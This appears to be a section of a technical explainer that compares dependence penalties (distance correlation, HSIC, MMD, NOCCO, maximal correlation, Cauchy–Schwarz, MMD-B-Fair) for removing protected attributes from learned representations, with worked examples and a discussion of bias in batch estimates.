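Zhen, Meng and colleagues, in *On the Versatile Uses of Partial Distance Correlation in Deep Learning*, replace the normalised ratio with the product of the two centred matrices, subject to an upper limit on each distance variance. Like clipping, this allows the model to lower the penalty by shrinking Z. Multiplying Z by 0.01 divides its squared distance variance by 10,000, which keeps it well within the limit. Preventing this would require a lower limit. The loss they describe for their experiments is the ordinary distance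 correlation, which does not have this problem.

One of those experiments shows why a vector's length is a poor measure of the information it contains. Zhen and colleagues trained a model to generate faces from named attributes, such as age and gender, plus a vector for everything else. An earlier method had tried to keep the attributes out of that vector by penalising its length. Zhen and colleagues used distance correlation instead, because a long vector can be independent of the attributes. A short vector can also reveal them completely, as the shrunken example shows. Their generated faces changed in one attribute while keeping features such as pose. This is encouraging, but a failed attempt to recover the attributes from the vector would be stronger evidence.

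The best remedy to start with is to fix each coordinate's variance and then use distance correlation. This prevents the model from lowering the penalty simply by shrinking the representation, and makes it harder for one large coordinate to dominate the distances.

### FairDisCo and mutual information

FairDisCo, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses a different formula under the name "distance covariance". It is a variational autoencoder, a model that learns to compress data and reconstruct it. For each person i, the encoder outputs a normal distribution with mean μᵢ and a variance for each coordinate, σᵢ², and draws Z from it. A decoder then reconstructs the input X from Z and S. Training maximises

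$$E[\log p(X \mid Z,S)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(Z \mid X,S)\,\|\,N(0,I)\big) - \beta V(Z,S)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which keeps each person's distribution close to a standard normal. The third, weighted by β, is the dependence penalty. The decoder receives S directly, so Z doesn't have to encode it. The encoder also takes S as input, so anyone using FairDisCo must supply the protected attribute for each new person.

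For two groups with densities p₀(z) and p₁(z), the penalty is

$$V(Z,S) = 2p^2(1-p)^2\int \big(p_1(z)-p_0(z)\big)^2\,dz$$

This has the same factor as standard distance covariance, but the integral of the squared difference between the two groups' densities replaces the energy distance. Each group's density is an average of normal distributions, one per person, so the integral has an exact formula. For each pair of people, the formula evaluates a normal density with mean μⱼ and variance σᵢ² + σⱼ² at μᵢ. It adds the average of these values within each group and subtracts twice the average over pairs with one person from each group.

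Huang and Liu object that real data may not be normally distributed. This matters less than it seems, because the encoder produces normal distributions by design, and a mixture of many normal distributions can take almost any shape. A more practical concern is that the penalty applies to the random draws, so the means μᵢ may reveal more about S if somebody later uses them without the noise.

Conversely, spreading the representation out lowers the densities and makes V smaller. In Liu and colleagues' fairness experiments, which used eight coordinates, doubling every mean and standard deviation would divide V by 2⁸ = 256 without hiding any protected information. The Kullback–Leibler term counteracts this spreading, but its relative influence falls as β grows.

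Liu and colleagues justify V by comparing it with two other measures. *Mutual information*, I(Z, S), measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about S. *Maximal correlation* is the highest ordinary correlation that any function of Z can have with any function of S. Both are zero only under independence, but they are hard to compute. If τ is an upper limit on the densities involved, Liu and colleagues prove that

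$$I(Z,S) \ge \frac{1-\ln 2}{\tau}\,V(Z,S)$$

They also show that when Z and S are nearly independent, mutual information is approximately half of a version of V that gives more weight to differences in regions with few people.

The inequality guarantees that V is small when mutual information is small. Secrecy requires the converse, that mutual information is small when V is small, which the inequality does not guarantee. For example, doubling the representation divides V by 256 but leaves mutual information unchanged.

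Their argument about maximal correlation has a similar gap. They show that V limits the covariance between a function f(Z) and a function g(S), and call this limit tighter than the one from mutual information. But their limit depends on the integral of f(z)⁴ over all z. If an attack outputs "yes" whenever z is above a threshold, f is 1 over an infinite range, so the integral is infinite and the result implies only that V is at least 0. The mutual information limit depends instead on the largest value of f, which is 1 for any yes-or-no attack, so it remains useful.

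In the experiments, V and an estimate of mutual information had a correlation of 0.89 across different values of β, and both fell towards zero as β increased. So V can work as a training signal in this model, even though its value alone does not limit what an attack could learn.

### Measuring one coordinate at a time

Some methods add up a dependence measure over the coordinates of Z. One is FairSAD, which *Fair Graph Representation Learning via Sensitive Attribute Disentanglement* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces for people connected in a network. It splits each representation into blocks and uses distance correlation to make the blocks independent of one another. For the protected attribute, it adds up the absolute ordinary covariance between S and each coordinate. That sum would be zero in the four-type example, even though a single coordinate reveals S completely.

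Replacing covariance with distance covariance would fix that case, but it would still miss information that only the coordinates together reveal, as with the pair of normal variables earlier. If Z is two independent coin flips, each −1 or +1, and S is 1 when they match and 0 otherwise, then each flip alone is independent of S and the sum is zero. For the whole vector, squared distance covariance is 0.146 and distance correlation is 0.53.

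Zhu and colleagues incorrectly argue that if the blocks are independent of one another, at most one can be related to S. For example, if S is 1 when two fair coins both land heads and 0 otherwise, the coins are independent but each is correlated with S.

Zhu and colleagues aimed for fair decisions and measured gaps in the model's predictions rather than the success of attacks. Removing the splitting step raised the demographic parity gap from 1.9 to 5.8 percentage points on one social network, but barely changed it on a credit dataset (2.5 and 2.4 points). The splitting step has other components, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of distance correlation.

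Measuring coordinates separately can reveal dependence that an irrelevant coordinate obscures in the whole-vector measure. In the example with the irrelevant ±50 coordinate, distance correlation was only 0.05 on the whole vector but would still be 0.67 on the first coordinate alone. It is therefore worth checking both, although only a zero on the whole vector implies full independence.

### Partial distance correlation

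The measures so far ignore the task label Y. Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities*, define a version that adjusts for a third variable. It starts from the distance matrices of Z, S and Y, centred in a slightly different way that gives an unbiased estimate of squared distance covariance. From the matrix for Z, it subtracts the multiple of the Y matrix that fits it best, and does the same for S. Partial distance correlation is the cosine of the angle between the two remainders, treated as long vectors. In the population, it can be calculated from ordinary distance correlations, written here as R:

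$$\mathrm{pdCor}(Z,S;Y) = \frac{R^2(Z,S) - R^2(Z,Y)\,R^2(S,Y)}{\sqrt{1-R^4(Z,Y)}\;\sqrt{1-R^4(S,Y)}}$$

A partial distance correlation of zero is not equivalent to conditional independence, which matters if it is used as a penalty for equalised odds. Székely and Rizzo give counterexamples in both directions. In the first, Y is standard normal, and Z and S each equal Y plus its own independent standard normal noise. Z and S are independent given Y, yet their partial distance correlation is 0.024. In the second, the three variables are jointly normal, with correlations of 0.224 between Z and S and 0.493 between each of them and Y. The partial distance correlation is exactly zero, but Z and S are dependent given Y, with an ordinary partial correlation of −0.025.

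Not all the errors are as small as those. In the earlier coin-flip example, where Z records whether Y and S differ, all three distance correlations in the formula are zero, so the partial distance correlation is also zero, even though Y and Z together determine S.

Partial distance correlation can also be negative. If Z and S are independent but both depend on Y, the first term in the numerator is zero and the second is subtracted from it. Minimising the measure directly would therefore push it below zero, so a penalty would have to use its square or absolute value. For equalised odds with few labels, the sum of the distance covariances within each label is safer, since it is zero only when Z and S are independent given Y.

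## Computing HSIC and related kernel measures

HSIC also compares people in pairs, but it uses similarity scores instead of distances. A *kernel* is a function that gives each pair of values such a score. The most common choice for Z is the Gaussian kernel:

$$k(z,z') = e^{-|z-z'|^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

The score is 1 when two representations are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The *bandwidth* σ sets how quickly it falls. The score is 0.61 at a distance of σ, 0.14 at 2σ and 0.01 at 3σ.

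### From similarity scores to HSIC

Every valid kernel gives the dot product of two lists of features without requiring us to build the lists. For example, if z is a single number, the kernel zz′ + z²z′² is the dot product of (z, z²) and (z′, z′²). The function that turns z into its list is the *feature map*, φ. Extra features can reveal dependence that ordinary covariance misses. In the four-type population from the previous section, people with S = 0 have z = 0 or z = 2, and people with S = 1 have z = 1. The covariance between z and S is zero, but z² averages 2 in the first group and 1 in the second.

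The Gaussian kernel corresponds to an infinitely long list of features. Computing HSIC doesn't require writing out this list, because HSIC uses only dot products, which the kernel gives directly.

HSIC also needs a kernel l for S, with feature map ψ. The *cross-covariance operator* contains the covariance between every feature of Z and every feature of S. If both feature lists are finite, the operator is a matrix, and HSIC is the sum of its squared entries.

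Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, describe the same quantity as a search for revealing functions. Take a function f of Z and a function g of S, each with a norm of 1, and make their covariance as large as possible. The norm limits how sharply a function can change, so the search favours smooth functions. The best pair are the first *singular functions*, and their covariance is the first *singular value*, γ₁. The second pair has the largest covariance among functions orthogonal to the first pair, and so on. Then

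$$\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,S) = \sum_i \gamma_i^2$$

Without the limit on the norm, a jagged function of Z could match S for every person in a sample even if Z and S were independent.

In the four-type population with σ = 1, the best f peaks at z = 1, where it is 0.60 higher than at z = 0 or z = 2. The best g separates the two groups. With two groups there is only one nonzero singular value, 0.21, and HSIC is its square, 0.044.

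### The estimate

For n people, the calculation resembles the one for distance covariance:

1. Put the similarity scores for Z in an n × n matrix K and those for S in a matrix L.
2. Double-centre both. In matrix notation this gives HKH and HLH, where H is the identity matrix minus a matrix whose entries are all 1/n.
3. Multiply matching entries and average over all n² positions:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}(Z,S) = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{trace}(KHLH)$$

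Some papers divide by (n − 1)² instead, which makes a difference of about 3% for 64 people.

For S, a common choice is the linear kernel on one-hot codes, which is 1 for two people in the same group and 0 otherwise. With the types in the order z = 0, 2, 1, 1 and σ = 1, the matrices for Z are

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0.135&0.607&0.607\\ 0.135&1&0.607&0.607\\ 0.607&0.607&1&1\\ 0.607&0.607&1&1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad HKH = \begin{pmatrix} 0.521&-0.344&-0.089&-0.089\\ -0.344&0.521&-0.089&-0.089\\ -0.089&-0.089&0.089&0.089\\ -0.089&-0.089&0.089&0.089 \end{pmatrix}$$

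The entries of HLH are 0.5 for two types in the same group and −0.5 for a mixed pair. The products sum to 0.177 in the top-left block, 0.355 over the eight mixed pairs and 0.177 in the bottom-right block, for a total of 0.709. Dividing by 16 gives 0.044 again.

### What a characteristic kernel adds

The true HSIC is zero whenever the variables are independent, but a zero implies independence only if the kernels are rich enough. A kernel is *characteristic* if different distributions always have different average feature lists.

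The kernel with features z and z² is not characteristic. Suppose one group has z = −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the other has z = 0 with probability 1/2 and z = −√2 or +√2 with probability 1/4 each. Both groups have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1, so this kernel gives an HSIC of zero even though z reveals the group exactly. The Gaussian, Laplacian and Matérn kernels are all characteristic and would give a nonzero HSIC.

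The linear kernel on one-hot codes is characteristic for categories, because the average one-hot code lists the share of people in each group. A linear kernel on age is not characteristic, because it captures only average age. If Z separates middle-aged people from a mixture of the young and the old, and both sets have the same average age, HSIC with that kernel is zero even though Z contains information about age. A Gaussian kernel on age would avoid this problem because it is characteristic.

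Akbari and colleagues point out that some earlier methods removed only the linear dependence between S and a kernel's features. This protects against a linear classifier applied to those features, but not against an attack that transforms them again. If the kernels are characteristic, a true HSIC of zero between the released vectors and S rules out both attacks.

### Two groups and MMD

When S has two values, HSIC reduces to maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance between the two groups' average feature lists, μ₀ and μ₁. Its square needs only three average similarities:

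$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = |\mu_1-\mu_0|^2 = K_{00} + K_{11} - 2K_{01}$$

Here K₀₀ and K₁₁ are the average similarities between two independent draws from the same group, and K₀₁ is the average similarity between one draw from each group.

To connect MMD with HSIC, let p be the share of people with S = 1. Shkabrii and colleagues use the fact that a group's indicator has a covariance with any feature equal to the group's share times its difference from the overall average. The overall average feature list is pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀, so

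$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Cov}(\phi(Z), 1_{S=1}) &= p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0)\\
\mathrm{Cov}(\phi(Z), 1_{S=0}) &= -p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0)
\end{aligned}$$

Adding the squared lengths gives

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,S) = 2p^2(1-p)^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2$$

In the example, K₀₀ = 0.568, K₁₁ = 1 and K₀₁ = 0.607, so the squared MMD is 0.355 and HSIC is 0.355/8 = 0.044. If S is a single 0-or-1 column instead of two one-hot columns, the linear kernel gives half this value, so λ must double to have the same effect.

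The factor in front is the same as for distance covariance, so small groups again contribute little. Penalising squared MMD directly removes this factor, although the estimate for a small group will still be noisy.

MMD only compares two distributions, whereas HSIC also works with continuous attributes. HSIC is itself a squared MMD between the joint distribution of Z and S and the distribution they would have if they were independent.

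### The bandwidth problem

If σ rises from 1 to 10 in the four-type population, HSIC falls from 0.044 to 0.0000093, a factor of almost 5,000. Yet Z has not changed, and z still determines S exactly.

With a wide kernel, functions of bounded norm can only vary slowly. At σ = 10, a function with a norm of 1 can be at most 0.0086 higher at z = 1 than its average over z = 0 and z = 2. An attack classifier isn't bound by this limit, so it can multiply the same function by 116 and separate the groups perfectly.

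A wide Gaussian kernel mostly compares averages. Expanding the exponential for large σ gives

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 \approx \frac{(m_1-m_0)^2}{\sigma^2} + \text{terms of order } \frac{1}{\sigma^4}$$

where m₀ and m₁ are the groups' mean values of z. The example has equal means, so only the smaller terms remain, and these come to about 0.75/σ⁴. A characteristic kernel guarantees that this is not exactly zero, but a loss function will barely respond to it.

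A very narrow kernel fails for a different reason. If σ is far smaller than the gap between any two people's representations, any two people's kernel similarity is close to zero. K is then almost the identity matrix, and the estimate is about 2p(1 − p)/n wherever the encoder places the representations. Small changes to the encoder barely affect the estimate, so the penalty gives training no useful gradient.

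Raising σ tenfold has the same effect as shrinking Z tenfold. An encoder trained with a fixed σ can therefore lower HSIC by shrinking Z without hiding S, just as it can with unnormalised distance covariance. The *median heuristic* prevents this by setting σ to the median distance between people. In the example the median is 1, which works well.

The median can still be a poor choice of bandwidth when an irrelevant coordinate dominates the distances. Suppose the encoder adds a second coordinate that is normal with standard deviation 10 and unrelated to z or S. The median distance rises to about 9.6, and HSIC at that bandwidth is 0.000006. At σ = 1 it would be 0.003, about 500 times larger. Standardising each coordinate first reduces this problem, and so does summing Gaussian kernels with several bandwidths. The HSIC of the summed kernel is the sum of the separate HSIC values, so a near-zero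 value from a wide kernel doesn't cancel out a larger value from a narrower one.

### Distance covariance is a form of HSIC

Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, proved that distance covariance is HSIC with a particular kernel:

$$k(z,z') = \tfrac12\big(|z| + |z'| - |z-z'|\big)$$

This formula can be turned around to recover the distance:

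$$|z-z'| = k(z,z) + k(z',z') - 2k(z,z')$$

The first two terms each depend on only one person, so double centring removes them. The centred distance matrix for Z is therefore −2HKH, and the one for S is −2HLH. Multiplying them gives

$$\mathrm{dCov}^2(Z,S) = 4\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,S)$$

By the same argument, energy distance is twice the squared MMD. In the four-type population, the distance kernels give an HSIC of 0.03125, which is one quarter of the squared distance covariance of 0.125 found earlier.

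Statisticians had looked for this link before without success. Kernels like the Gaussian, which depend only on z − z′, correspond to a frequency weight with a finite total. The weight in distance covariance has an infinite total, so these kernels cannot reproduce it. The distance kernel can, because it also depends on where z and z′ are relative to the origin. Moving the origin changes the kernel but not HSIC.

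Because of this equivalence, choosing between distance covariance and HSIC means choosing a kernel or its corresponding distance. For the Gaussian kernel, that distance is 2 − 2k(z, z′), which levels off at 2 for people whose z values are far apart. This limits the influence of outliers, but the kernel requires a bandwidth. Ordinary distance needs no bandwidth, but it keeps growing, which gives more influence to outliers and to coordinates with a wide spread.

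Distance covariance also depends on the exponent q in |z − z′|^q, which is usually set to 1. Sejdinovic and colleagues report that other exponents can give more powerful tests. In the four-type population, the energy distance is 2 − 2^(q−1), which is 1.29 at q = 0.5, 1 at q = 1 and 0.59 at q = 1.5. It is zero at q = 2 because squared distances compare only the groups' means, which are equal here.

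### Normalised measures and maximal correlation

Li and colleagues explain that HSIC's sensitivity to kernel settings matters for training because the settings of the kernel on S appear only in the penalty. A training procedure that can adjust them can therefore lower the loss without making the predictions any fairer.

*Centred kernel alignment* divides HSIC by the two variables' HSIC with themselves:

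$$\mathrm{CKA}(Z,S) = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,S)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,Z)\;\mathrm{HSIC}(S,S)}}$$

With distance kernels, normalized HSIC equals squared distance correlation. The normalization cancels any constant that multiplies a kernel, but the value still depends on the bandwidth σ. In the example, it is 0.38 at σ = 1 and 0.004 at σ = 10.

Li and colleagues use a stronger normalisation called NOCCO, short for *normalised cross-covariance operator*. It rescales each direction in feature space separately:

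$$\mathrm{trace}(R_Z R_S), \quad R_Z = HKH\,(HKH + n\varepsilon I)^{-1}, \quad R_S = HLH\,(HLH + n\varepsilon I)^{-1}$$

The small constant ε stabilizes the inverses, but it must also be chosen. With ε = 0.001, the measure is 0.99 at σ = 1 and 0.02 at σ = 10. Lowering ε to 0.000001 raises the value at σ = 10 to 0.95. In a sample, however, a very small ε lets the functions fit each person individually. If there are two groups and all the representations differ, the measure is then close to 1 even when Z and S are independent.

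Li and colleagues also normalise only the part that involves S, so their regression model still has an exact solution. With a sufficiently rich kernel on S, the penalty measures how much of the variance in the predictions S can explain, whatever the kernel's settings, but it still compares only average predictions.

Maximal correlation, which allows any function of Z and any function of S, drops the smoothness limit: each function needs a variance of 1 instead of a norm of 1. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2020), in *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning*, use it to penalise both marginal and conditional dependence. For variables with a limited number of values, they compute it from the singular values of the matrix

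$$B(s,z) = \frac{P(s,z)}{\sqrt{P(s)\,P(z)}}$$

The largest singular value is always 1 and contains no information about dependence. The second is the maximal correlation. In the four-type population,

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.707&0&0.707\\ 0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

with columns for z = 0, 1 and 2. Both singular values are 1, so the maximal correlation is 1, as it should be when z determines S. Rescaling z makes no difference.

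Lee, Bu and colleagues use several singular values instead of just the second, because a single pair of functions may miss other forms of dependence. When dependence is weak, half the sum of the squares of these singular values approximates mutual information. For discrete data, they find the best features with one matrix decomposition, without gradient descent.

Allowing any function of a vector with hundreds of continuous coordinates is too permissive, because if everyone in a sample has a different vector, some function will match the protected attribute S perfectly. A practical method must restrict the functions, for example to those a small neural network can compute. The choice of restriction then replaces the choice of kernel bandwidth.

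### How much the kernel matters in practice

In FairSplit, the head reads only one half of the split embedding. Shkabrii and colleagues tested kernel choices for FairSplit on the CelebA attractiveness task, with gender as the protected attribute. They changed only the kernel or its bandwidth and averaged results over five runs. Average precision measures how well the model ranks positives above negatives.

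| Kernel on Z | Demographic parity gap (points) | Average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 52.8 | 84.5 |
| Gaussian, σ = 2 | 24.7 | 80.8 |
| Gaussian, σ = 3 | 19.9 | 80.7 |
| Gaussian, σ = 4 | 19.9 | 81.0 |
| Gaussian, σ = 5 | 18.3 | 80.4 |
| Gaussian, σ = 10 | 20.8 | 79.3 |
| Matérn 3/2, σ = 5 | 18.6 | 80.5 |
| Laplacian, σ = 5 | 35.4 | 78.1 |

The Gaussian results were fairly stable between σ = 3 and σ = 10. With the other settings unchanged, the Laplacian kernel did much worse on both measures, though a different penalty weight might have suited it better.

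These bandwidths can't be compared directly with those in the worked example. FairSplit uses NOCCO, which reduces the effect of bandwidth. FairSplit also multiplies σ by the square root of the number of coordinates, so with 512 coordinates, σ = 5 gives an actual bandwidth of about 113.

The experiment also measured only the head's decisions. At σ = 5, the setting with the smallest gap, a small neural network still recovered gender with 94.5% balanced accuracy from the half that the head reads. Someone who wants to hide the protected attribute should therefore choose the bandwidth by running attacks that try to recover it, rather than by comparing parity gaps.

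### The Cauchy–Schwarz penalty

MMD measures the distance between two groups' average feature lists. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, propose measuring the angle between them instead. In terms of the same three average similarities, their penalty is

$$D_{\mathrm{CS}} = \log K_{00} + \log K_{11} - 2\log K_{01}$$

The penalty uses the angle between the two groups' average feature lists. It is meant to ignore differences in the lists' lengths, which depend on how tightly each group clusters. With a Gaussian kernel, its true value is zero only if the two distributions are equal. The angle still depends on the bandwidth, and in the four-type population the penalty falls from 0.43 at σ = 1 to 0.00005 at σ = 10, much as squared MMD does.

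Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that their Cauchy–Schwarz penalty gives a tighter bound than Kullback–Leibler divergence because, for normal distributions, the penalty is never larger than the divergence. This shows that a small divergence implies a small penalty, but a guarantee for someone minimising the penalty would need the converse.

The experimental results are more persuasive. Liu, Chen and colleagues applied the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty to predictions on three tabular datasets, Adult, COMPAS and ACS-I, with either gender or race as the protected attribute. In all six cases it produced a smaller average demographic parity gap than MMD or HSIC. For race on Adult, a census dataset for predicting high income, the gap was 13.5 points without a penalty, 7.9 with HSIC, 2.6 with MMD and 2.2 with Cauchy–Schwarz. For gender on Adult, all three penalties gave gaps of 2.4 to 2.7 points, but HSIC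 raised the gap in true positive rates from 8.4 to 18.5 points, while Cauchy–Schwarz cut it by 73%.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the choice of measure, because Liu, Chen and colleagues applied the MMD penalty to the representation but the HSIC and Cauchy–Schwarz penalties to the predictions. They also used only a Gaussian kernel with the median heuristic and left other choices for later work. The results support using the penalty to make a fixed head's decisions fair, but they provide no evidence about whether it hides S in Z.

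### Minimising the power of a test

*MMD-B-Fair* (Deka and Sutherland, 2023) is based on a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. The test's *power* is the probability that it detects a real difference. The method trains the encoder so that the test has little power to distinguish the protected groups but high power to distinguish the task labels. The training objective also includes the usual classification loss.

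Using power puts both goals on the same scale, from 0 to 1. If the loss subtracted one normalised MMD from the other, the encoder could keep lowering it by further separating task labels that were already easy to distinguish, while S remained detectable in the representation.

The standard MMD test was hard to use for this purpose. Its threshold normally comes from repeatedly shuffling the group labels, which takes perhaps a hundred times as many matrix–vector multiplications as computing MMD. Training also rarely pushed the test's power below about 0.5, because the threshold and MMD were estimated from the same data and moved together.

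Deka and Sutherland therefore minimise the power of a *block test*. This test would divide the data into b blocks of B people from each group, estimate squared MMD in each block and average the results. The average is approximately normal, so the power has a simple formula:

$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{b}\,\frac{\mathrm{MMD}^2}{\sqrt{V_B}} - t_\alpha\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, V_B is the variance of one block's estimate, and t_α sets the false-alarm rate α. At a 5% false-alarm rate, t_α is 1.645, and the power falls to 5% when MMD is zero. Training uses the formula without dividing the data into blocks.

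With a single Gaussian kernel, the encoder could retain protected information at a scale the kernel misses. Deka and Sutherland use a grid of Gaussian bandwidths to prevent this. The grid takes less computation than training a second network to find the kernel that best detects this information, but it still has to cover the relevant scales.

They then tried to recover S from the finished representations with two-layer neural networks. On Adult, accuracy stayed at about 50% at every penalty weight for both the marginal and conditional versions of the method. On COMPAS and a health insurance dataset, the networks did better than chance.

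Deka and Sutherland also found leakage on Adult with a more sensitive test, in which they trained a new kernel to distinguish the groups and tested 64 samples at a time. For the marginal version, the test detected a difference more often than chance would explain at every penalty weight. It detected a difference less often for the conditional version. The test combines evidence from many people, so it can detect a difference too small to identify individuals reliably.

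The conditional version also did better with new heads. Deka and Sutherland trained heads on the representations from the health insurance data to predict five other conditions, with no fairness penalty. Accuracy was similar for both versions, but the demographic parity gaps were 4 to 18 points with the conditional version and 13 to 34 with the marginal one. This is surprising because demographic parity is the marginal version's target. Deka and Sutherland note that the marginal version struggles when Y and S are strongly correlated, since it must then remove and preserve much of the same information.

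### Comparing the measures

For a single binary attribute, most of these measures can work if the scale is right. For continuous attributes, the options are distance correlation, HSIC and its normalised versions, or maximal correlation. Distance correlation on standardised coordinates is the simplest starting point because it has no bandwidth to choose. HSIC with several bandwidths is a useful alternative when differences between groups are much smaller than the overall spread of Z.

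| Measure | What it detects | Settings | Protected attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance correlation | Any dependence | Exponent, usually 1; scale of each coordinate | Categorical, continuous or several |
| HSIC, Gaussian kernel on Z | Any dependence, if the kernel on S is characteristic | Bandwidth; kernel on S | Categorical, continuous or several |
| HSIC, linear kernel on Z | Differences in the average of Z | Kernel on S | Categorical, continuous or several |
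| MMD, Gaussian kernel | Any difference between two groups | Bandwidth | Two groups at a time |
| Centred kernel alignment | Same as HSIC with the same kernels | Same as HSIC | Same as HSIC |
| NOCCO | Any dependence, with characteristic kernels | Kernels, bandwidths and ε | Categorical, continuous or several |
| Maximal correlation | Any dependence that the allowed functions can express | Allowed functions; number of singular values | Categorical or continuous |
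| Cauchy–Schwarz, Gaussian kernel | Any difference between two groups | Bandwidth | Two groups; extensions to several attributes |
| MMD-B-Fair | Differences that a block test can detect | Bandwidth grid; number and size of blocks; false-alarm rate | Two-valued |

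## Estimating the penalty on batches and what it costs to compute

The four-type population in the earlier examples was small enough to measure exactly. A real training set may contain 50,000 people, and their representations change every time training updates the encoder. Recomputing all of them at every step would be far too slow, so each step uses a *batch*, a random sample of perhaps 128 or 1,024 people, to compute both the task loss and the dependence penalty. The penalty is therefore an estimate, and its error depends on the size of the batch and on who is in it.

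### Biased and unbiased estimates

The sample formulas given so far for distance covariance and HSIC are biased, and are positive on average even when Z and S are independent. The bias comes from the diagonals of the two matrices. Each person is at distance zero from themselves in both Z and S, so n of the n² entries agree whatever the representation contains.

For distance covariance, the size of this effect has an exact formula. Let ā and b̄ be the means of the two distance matrices. If we shuffle the values of S at random among the people in a batch, which destroys any real link with Z, the biased squared distance covariance averages

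$$\frac{\bar a\,\bar b}{n-1}$$

With two equal groups and an average distance of 1 in Z, this floor is 0.0079 for a batch of 64 and 0.0005 for a batch of 1,024.

An unbiased estimate subtracts the floor. Huo and Székely (2014), in *Fast Computing for Distance Covariance*, write it in terms of the pairwise distances, the row sums a_k and b_k, and the totals a_Σ and b_Σ:

$$\frac{\sum_{k\neq l} a_{kl}b_{kl}}{n(n-3)} - \frac{2\sum_k a_k b_k}{n(n-2)(n-3)} + \frac{a_\Sigma\, b_\Sigma}{n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)}$$

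The unbiased estimate needs at least four people. In a batch that contains each of the four types once, z is 0 and 2 for the people with S = 0, and 1 for both people with S = 1. The biased estimate is 0.125, as before. In the unbiased formula, the three sums are 8, 24 and 12 × 8 = 96, so the estimate is 8/4 − 48/8 + 96/24 = 2 − 6 + 4 = 0.

The unbiased estimate is zero, even though z determines S in this population, because four people are too few for distance covariance to tell the real labels from shuffled ones. Suppose we relabel the batch so that the person with z = 0 and one person with z = 1 form one group, and the other two people form the second. The biased estimate is still 0.125, as it is for every way of splitting the four people into two pairs.

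The unbiased estimate can also be negative. For HSIC with a Gaussian kernel and σ = 1, the same batch gives −0.026, compared with a biased value of 0.044. A negative value reflects sampling noise around a small or zero true value. Replacing negative values with zero, or squaring the estimate, makes the average positive again.

Li, Sutherland and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Kernel Dependence Maximization*, note that the usual HSIC estimate has a bias of order 1/n and that an unbiased estimate takes the same amount of computation. Shi and colleagues use the unbiased estimate of distance covariance in their penalty.

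### Does the bias affect training?

The floor affects training because it is proportional to ā, the average distance between representations, which the encoder can reduce by shrinking Z. This adds slightly to the scale problem described earlier, and the effect is stronger in small batches.

Normalising removes the reward for shrinking but makes the floor much more visible. Suppose every pair of representations is the same distance apart, which is nearly true when Z has hundreds of independent coordinates with similar spreads. The distances then contain no information about S. With two equal groups, the biased squared distance correlation is nevertheless

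$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

For a batch of 128, that is 0.089, or a distance correlation of 0.30 after taking the square root, so a training log that shows 0.30 could mean that Z and S are independent. If Z is instead a single normally distributed coordinate, the floor is a distance correlation of about 0.12. The encoder can therefore lower the distance correlation by concentrating the spread of Z in fewer coordinates, without removing any information about S.

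The remedy is to use unbiased estimates in both the numerator and the denominator, and to omit the final square root because the ratio can be negative. The ratio isn't exactly unbiased, but it is centred close to zero under independence.

### What averaging over batches can and cannot fix

The unbiased estimate from a single batch of four is unreliable, but averaging the estimates from many batches gives the right answer. Suppose we draw four people at random from the four-type population. The estimate is 2/3 if the batch has two people from each group and the two with S = 0 share the same z, which happens with probability 3/16. Otherwise it is 0. The average is therefore 3/16 × 2/3 = 0.125, which is the true value.

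This works for any batch size because, as Huo and Székely prove, the unbiased estimate is a *U-statistic*, an average of one fixed function over every set of four people in the sample. Averaging the estimate over all possible batches gives the same value as computing it once on the whole training set, so using batches adds noise to the unbiased penalty but no bias. With the biased estimate, averaging even a million batches of 64 leaves the bias of a single batch of 64.

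The typical error of the unbiased estimate falls in proportion to 1/n if Z and S are independent, but only in proportion to 1/√n if they are still dependent, although the true value being estimated is then above zero.

Huang and Liu try to say how large a batch needs to be. For predictions and attributes without extreme values, they prove that the probability of the biased estimate being wrong by more than ε is at most

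$$\frac{C}{n} + n\,C_\varepsilon\, e^{-\sqrt{n/\log n}}$$

They present this as a guide to choosing the batch size, but it leaves the constants C and C_ε unspecified, so it shows that larger batches help but not whether 128 is enough. A more useful check is to freeze the encoder, compute the unbiased penalty on a few hundred batches, and compare its average with its spread.

*Gradient accumulation*, a common way to imitate a large batch when memory is short, adds up the gradients from several small batches before updating the model. For the task loss, eight batches of 128 are equivalent to one batch of 1,024. Accumulation helps less with the penalty, which compares pairs of people, because it never compares people in different batches. Eight batches of 128 contain 65,024 pairs, while one batch of 1,024 contains 523,776.

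### Rare groups

If a group makes up 5% of the data, a random batch of 128 has about six of its members. About one batch in nine has fewer than four, and one in ninety has fewer than two. For a 1% group, 28% of batches have no members at all, so the penalty does nothing about that group in those batches.

The bias is also worse for rare groups, because it depends on the size of the group and not just the size of the batch. For two groups with m₀ and m₁ members in the batch, the biased estimate of the energy distance is too high by

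$$\frac{D_{00}}{m_0} + \frac{D_{11}}{m_1}$$

on average, where D₀₀ and D₁₁ are the average distances within the groups. With 122 and 6 members and average distances of 1, the excess is 0.17, nearly all of it from the small group. Averaging only over pairs of different people removes it. Li, Sutherland and colleagues faced an extreme version of this problem. They trained an image model by raising the HSIC between each representation and the identity of the original image, so every "group" was a set of altered copies of one image, usually just two. They used the ordinary biased estimate for another term in their loss, where the large batch made the bias negligible, but derived a corrected estimate for this one.

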